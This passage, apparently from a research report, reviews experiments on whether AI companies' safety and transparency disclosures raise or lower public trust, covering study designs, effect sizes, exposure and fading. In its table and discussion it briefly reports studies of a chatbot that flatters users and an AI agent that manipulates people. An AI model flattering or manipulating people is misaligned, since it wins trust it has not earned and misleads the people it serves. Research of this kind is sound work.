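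Researchers could randomly split such a panel into three groups. One would read a real warning from Amodei, another the same words attributed to a university scientist, and the third a neutral text about Anthropic. Comparing the Amodei group with the neutral group would show how the warning affected trust in the company. Comparing the Amodei group with the scientist group would show whether it matters that the warning comes from someone who sells the technology.

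### Why the results seem to clash

Some of these experiments found that disclosure raises trust, and others that it lowers it. The table compares six of them.

| Study | What people learned | What they judged | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prissé and colleagues | an invented company explains its AI fully | the company | large rise |
| Pfeuffer | an invented product scores well on trustworthiness | the product | rise |
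| Tausch and colleagues | an outside body certified an AI adviser | the adviser | none detectable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | a chatbot may flatter them | the chatbot | small fall |
| Schilke and Reimann | a person or organisation used AI | that person or organisation | fall |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | an AI agent is manipulating them | the agent | large fall |

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate what a company discloses from the act of disclosing it. Trust rose when people learned something good and fell when they learned something bad. Prissé's participants learned only that a company was open, so nothing offset the trust it gained from openness. A company that admits a fault may gain some trust for its candour but lose more because of the fault.

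An experiment could separately measure the credit a company gets for candour and the trust it loses by disclosing a fault it could have kept secret. It would use four versions of a story about one company: the company discloses a clean test result, it discloses a fault, a journalist exposes the same fault, or there is no news about testing. The first effect would be the difference in trust between the disclosed and exposed faults, and the second would be the difference between the disclosed fault and no news. Schilke and Reimann's studies cover every condition except the clean result, but they test disclosure of AI use rather than of a safety fault.

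The choice of company also matters. An invented company has no past, so one sentence can decide its grade. Nearly everyone has an opinion of Google or Meta from years of using their products, and the same sentence would probably change that opinion much less. Anthropic is in between, since most Americans had no opinion of it in the spring of 2026. Results for invented companies may therefore be a better guide to Anthropic than to Google.

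The number of versions each person saw may explain some of the remaining differences between results. Prissé and Pfeuffer showed each person many versions, which makes differences easy to notice. Tausch and Ibrahim showed each person one version, and found small effects or none. People usually read about one company at a time, which is more like the single-version studies. This explanation is incomplete, because the first experiment by de Almeida and colleagues also compared separate groups, and its label raised trust.

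A fall in trust is also sometimes the right result. People trusted Ibrahim's chatbot more because it flattered them, and the warning removed part of that extra trust. To say whether people reacted too much or too little, researchers need to work out how much they should have reacted. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated market for AI products. They varied how many products were poor and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of an ideally rational buyer. Safety frameworks lack such a benchmark because nobody knows the true risk.

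### Exposure and duration outside the laboratory

These studies put the disclosure in front of participants rather than leaving them to find it. Prajod's readers were told to read the notice before the article, and Ibrahim's banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat. Researchers also exclude inattentive participants. De Almeida and colleagues dropped 38 people from their first experiment for this reason, more than a fifth of respondents. The public probably reads corporate documents more like those 38 than like the 128 who remained.

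An effect measured in an experiment can be much harder to detect in public polls. If a real safety notice had the same effect as Ibrahim's warning (d = 0.18) on people who saw it, but only 10% of the public did, the average effect across the population would be 0.018. A pollster would need about 48,000 people in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment needed about 650 people per group because everyone saw the banner.

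The experiments also don't show how long an effect lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust straight after the conversation, and participants in Tausch's study only read that five years had passed. Suppose a disclosure lowers trust by 10 points among those who read it, and half of the remaining effect fades each month. After three months the effect would be 1.25 points, compared with 10 if it did not fade. Repeated interviews with a standing panel like Nikolova and Angrisani's could show whether the effect fades.

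The participants also come from few countries. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) point out in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that the experiments they review on disclosing AI use come only from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. The studies of certificates rely heavily on people in German-speaking countries, where the certifier TÜV is widely known. An American who has never heard of TÜV might be indifferent to the same seal, or might ask who paid for it.
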